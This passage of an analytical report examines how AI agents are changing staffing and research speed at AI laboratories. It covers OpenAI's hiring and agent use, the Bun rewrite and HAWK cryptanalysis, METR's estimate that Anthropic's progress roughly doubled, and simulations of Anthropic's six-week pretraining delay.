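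The etching contest at Lam Research is a small example of judgement replacing trials. Experienced engineers, and algorithms that took over from them at the right moment, saved money by choosing better trials rather than by having more people choose them. This supports Davidson's point about cleverer researchers, though even the cheapest combination of engineer and algorithm needed many trials.

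## What has automation done so far to staffing and research speed at AI laboratories?

AI agents now write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, but there is no clear sign that they need fewer people as a result. Agents have finished some very large jobs in days, though research as a whole has sped up much less. The most detailed outside estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, and forecasters disagree about how much of that acceleration is due to AI.

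### Hiring and daily work

There is even less public evidence about research staff at AI laboratories than at chipmakers. TSMC reports professionals and technicians separately, but Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear to publish regular counts of their researchers, and Google DeepMind's are counted only in the total for its parent company, Alphabet.

OpenAI is still recruiting. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, an unofficial tracker of job advertisements, counted 749 open positions there on 21 August 2026, spread over 33 teams. The ten longest-open positions were all technical, and one, for a researcher in robustness and safety training, had been open for more than three years. A company may leave an advertisement up to invite applications at any time, though, and many of the 749 jobs may be unrelated to research. The count makes a general hiring freeze unlikely, but it can't show how many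 researchers OpenAI would want if it had no agents.

OpenAI reports that its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once, and that use is growing faster among researchers than on the company's other teams. The researchers contribute code faster, run more experiments and give the agents more complex work than before. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

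None of this is easy to convert into a measure of labour saved. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that OpenAI's figure counts running time, not discoveries or successful experiments. An agent that runs for eight hours without producing anything useful still adds a full workday to the total.

The share of code that AI writes is also a poor guide to research speed. Even if AI wrote every line and coding took no time, researchers who used to spend half their time on code would work at most twice as fast, by Amdahl's law. If they had spent a fifth of their time on it, the limit would be 1.25 times. Researchers can gain more by changing how they work, for instance by testing ten ideas instead of picking one. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article by a language model, quotes Anthropic staff who describe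 doing this. One says that people can "spam 10 ideas" and see which succeed, and another says that they are "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) also reports that top researchers at OpenAI run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. At that rate, one researcher's bills would reach $5.75 million over a year of 250 working days, far more than most salaries. If the figure uses public prices, OpenAI's real cost is probably lower. Even so, a company that spends on this scale must be hoping for more research, because it can hardly expect to recover the money by cutting its payroll.

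### Large jobs with cheap checks

The largest savings in time and labor come from jobs in which a computer can check the work. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner described moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Claude rewrote Bun's roughly 535,000 lines in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

No engineer can read that much code carefully, but a port doesn't require it because the old program already shows what the new one should do. The Rust compiler rejects many kinds of mistake, and tests can compare the two versions' behaviour thousands of times with almost no effort. Agents can fix failures one by one without asking a person to check each repair.

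Anthropic published the second case the same month, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves its key strength. Finding it took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Key strength is measured in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work, so attacking a 128-bit key would take about 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

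Such an attack is hard to find but much easier to check. A cryptographer can follow the mathematical argument and can also test the method on a small version of the scheme to see whether it recovers the secret key. In this respect both jobs resemble correcting chip masks, where software measures the remaining error after every round without relying on an engineer's opinion.

These two jobs give little reason to expect similar savings on a new way of training models, which may have to be tested in a large and expensive run. Neither job had to wait for such runs, so they are weak evidence of how far labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. Both are also successes that somebody chose to publish, and the average cost of a useful attack would have to include any failed attempts on other schemes.

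### How agents do on research tasks

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (Ammon News, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first goal. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

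OpenAI set this goal, wrote the definition and made the measurements itself. A system could meet the definition by completing some tasks that take several days while failing at many shorter ones.

OpenAI's agents seem to be better at some research tasks than others. Udinmwen reported in November that they completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference.

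How much time such agents save depends on how long it takes to check their work. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. If a researcher gives every task to an agent first and redoes the failures from scratch, a 46% success rate cuts the average time to about 2.1 hours, a saving of 29%. With a 79% success rate the saving is 62%, and with a 25% success rate it is 8%. But if a check takes an hour and a half, the researcher with the 46% agent spends slightly more than three hours per task and would do better to work alone. This is one reason an agent can save a lot of time on a port but very little on a research question of the same length.

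Anthropic has measured progress by the length of the tasks its models can finish. According to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*, Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, could reliably complete tasks that take people four minutes, while Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of 12 hours, 180 times as long. The time it took for task length to double had fallen from seven months to about four. Length is only one part of difficulty, so these results are not directly comparable with OpenAI's. An agent may do better on a 12-hour programming job with good tests than on a three-hour research task without them.

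Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues work at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a California nonprofit that tests AI models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), they also warn that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Longer tasks make testing slower and more expensive, because someone has to find out how long each task takes a skilled person.

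### Researchers' estimates of their own speed

Researchers report larger gains than the laboratories' overall progress would suggest. A thread that wunan quoted on the forum LessWrong describes a survey in an earlier Anthropic system card, the document that accompanies a new model. Heavy users of AI estimated their own speed-up at a median of two times and a mean of more than three, so a few must have given very high figures. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that by November 2026, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models.

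These numbers are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

The engineers who estimated the savings from TCAD faced a similar difficulty, because they had to imagine the same project without the software. A researcher whose agents produce 20 analyses in a day might say that the work would have taken two weeks by hand. But without agents, she would probably have done only the two or three analyses that mattered most. Her speed-up on the 20 analyses is real, but it overstates how much faster she gets the answers she needs.

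### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR made a more ambitious attempt to measure the speed of research as a whole. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

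The published estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, possibly because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is around twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

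| Estimate | Speed of what | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (median), over 3 (mean) | Heavy users' own work | Survey in an earlier Anthropic system card |
| About 12 times | Anthropic staff's own work | Informal reports, autumn 2026 |
| 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | Improvement of Anthropic's models | Benchmark scores before and after October 2025 |
| 1.4 times | Improvement of models from all developers | The same comparison with more companies |

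Anthropic's newer, unreleased models change the result considerably. They make it harder to believe that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could argue this from the public models alone. The unreleased models also raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in a recent system card for a Claude Haiku model. The card for Claude Opus 5.5, published six weeks before METR's report, had given at least 1.5.

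Outsiders cannot check most of the case because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did so to protect information that could help its competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The benchmarks consist largely of tasks with clear answers, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), so usefulness in messier work may have grown more slowly.

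A twofold speed-up matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. According to Cotra, the company counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" once it is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI below that level. A private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In it, Anthropic called a speed-up of more than two plausible, but thought its central estimate, just below two, was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from one of the report's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

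With an uncertainty as wide as METR's, the difference between 1.97 and 2 has no scientific meaning, but it does show that a laboratory has some choice in how it describes the same data. Anthropic has incentives to report both slower and faster progress, since a factor of two would cross a safety threshold, while fast progress appeals to investors. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), reads the company's share filing as making self-improving AI research its core business plan.

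### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes probably contributed to the faster pace in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, the simplest reading is that AI contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change.

Cotra, who also works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that researchers must have sped up much more than twofold. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute, and only the algorithms benefit directly from faster researchers. If each had contributed half of the earlier progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they had contributed two thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow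 for uncertainty.

Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. Cotra gives the two equal weight, with an elasticity of 1, and assumes that experiment compute grows at its usual rate. Labour then has to increase by the square of the speed-up, so progressing two to three times faster takes four to nine times the labour. She raises this to perhaps ten, because a faster laboratory also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, while its human staff keeps growing at about the old rate. She notes that this is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff report. The agreement is encouraging but not very strong, since her range is wide and the reports are informal.

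Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption about experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, so the company has good reason to give them more compute as well. He uses a formula in which

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose AI doubles labour productivity and the company responds by doubling its research compute. Progress then doubles, with labour contributing a factor of 1.46 and compute a factor of 1.37. If compute had stayed fixed, labour would have had to become about 3.5 times as productive to double progress.

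On this view, AI accounts for only 55% of the 80% that METR attributed to it, or 44% of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Tadepalli's argument concerns compute for experiments. However, he assumes that each additional unit of compute costs the same. A laboratory may have to buy scarce chips or take them from its customers, so it would add less compute than the formula implies. According to Barlark's summary of Tadepalli's numbers, AI would account for the full 80% only if the marginal cost of compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling.

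The disagreement affects predictions of future research speed. If AI labour alone produced most of the gain, better models might keep accelerating research even on the same chips. If much of the gain came from giving researchers more experiments, the pace depends on how long Anthropic can keep adding compute. METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year, but this could be because Anthropic will have enough compute in that time.

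### The pretraining delay

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continued, so the delay provided a rough test of how much progress depends on large training runs.

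If large runs were the only limit on progress, postponing them by about six weeks should delay everything that follows by the same amount. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modelled the effect on the arrival of dangerous capabilities and found a median delay of only two to three days, or 5–7% of the postponement. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

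The most important assumption is that research continues. Anthropic's staff and existing AI models keep looking for better algorithms, and the January run can use whatever they find. The company mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers during the six weeks they have to work without it. For example, if the new model would have made research 5% faster than the old one does, the company would lose about two days of research progress over those six weeks.

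The estimate also covers a single postponement. Anthropic has separately decided, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If it kept doing this throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland expects a median delay of about two weeks to the full automation of AI research, and about four weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The 14-day wait would delay progress more than the six-week postponement because it applies to every new model and the delays accumulate.

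Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They give much the same explanation for why the effect isn't larger: researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

All these numbers come from a simulation, so they show what follows from its assumptions, not what holds Anthropic back in practice. The assumption about continuing research is reasonable for improvements that small runs can test, but more doubtful for methods whose benefits appear only at large scale. If researchers need the big run to test such a method, postponing the run delays the answer by the full six weeks.

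Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with the forecast, since a competitor could take the lead in that time even if dangerous capabilities arrived at nearly the same date.

Anthropic's progress in 2027 may show whether the model was right, but the evidence will be hard to interpret. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), pointed out that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. A slowdown could result from that move as easily as from the late training run.

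### Labour saved, moved or added

The Bun and HAWK cases are the best evidence that AI saves labour on a task, but even there it may not have replaced much work that people would otherwise have done. A team might never have rewritten half a million lines by hand, and Anthropic might not have paid cryptographers to study HAWK for months. Mask correction was similar, since people had never done most of it by hand.

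According to OpenAI, its researchers once wrote code and started experiments, but now direct several agents and judge the results. Some chip engineers made a similar move towards supervision when they came to spend their time calibrating and interpreting simulations. But AI agents are also taking over some of the supervision, whereas chip engineers still had to notice when a simulator gave an implausible result. The agents are much better at checking training runs than at writing difficult inference code, which leaves people with some of the hardest programming as well as the decisions.

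Research headcount is too poorly documented, and automation too recent, to show whether AI has reduced the need for researchers. A laboratory can hire more people while needing fewer for each project, as chip companies may have done. OpenAI describes its system as an intern, so agents could reduce the hiring of beginners before they affect total headcount, but a list of open positions wouldn't reveal this.

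METR has compared only one year of faster progress with the period before it, so it is also too early to know whether the faster pace will last. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of compounding gains leads to superintelligence within a year. In chipmaking, simulation kept improving, but engineers reported saving about the same share of development time as in the first survey six years earlier, perhaps because transistors had become harder to develop.
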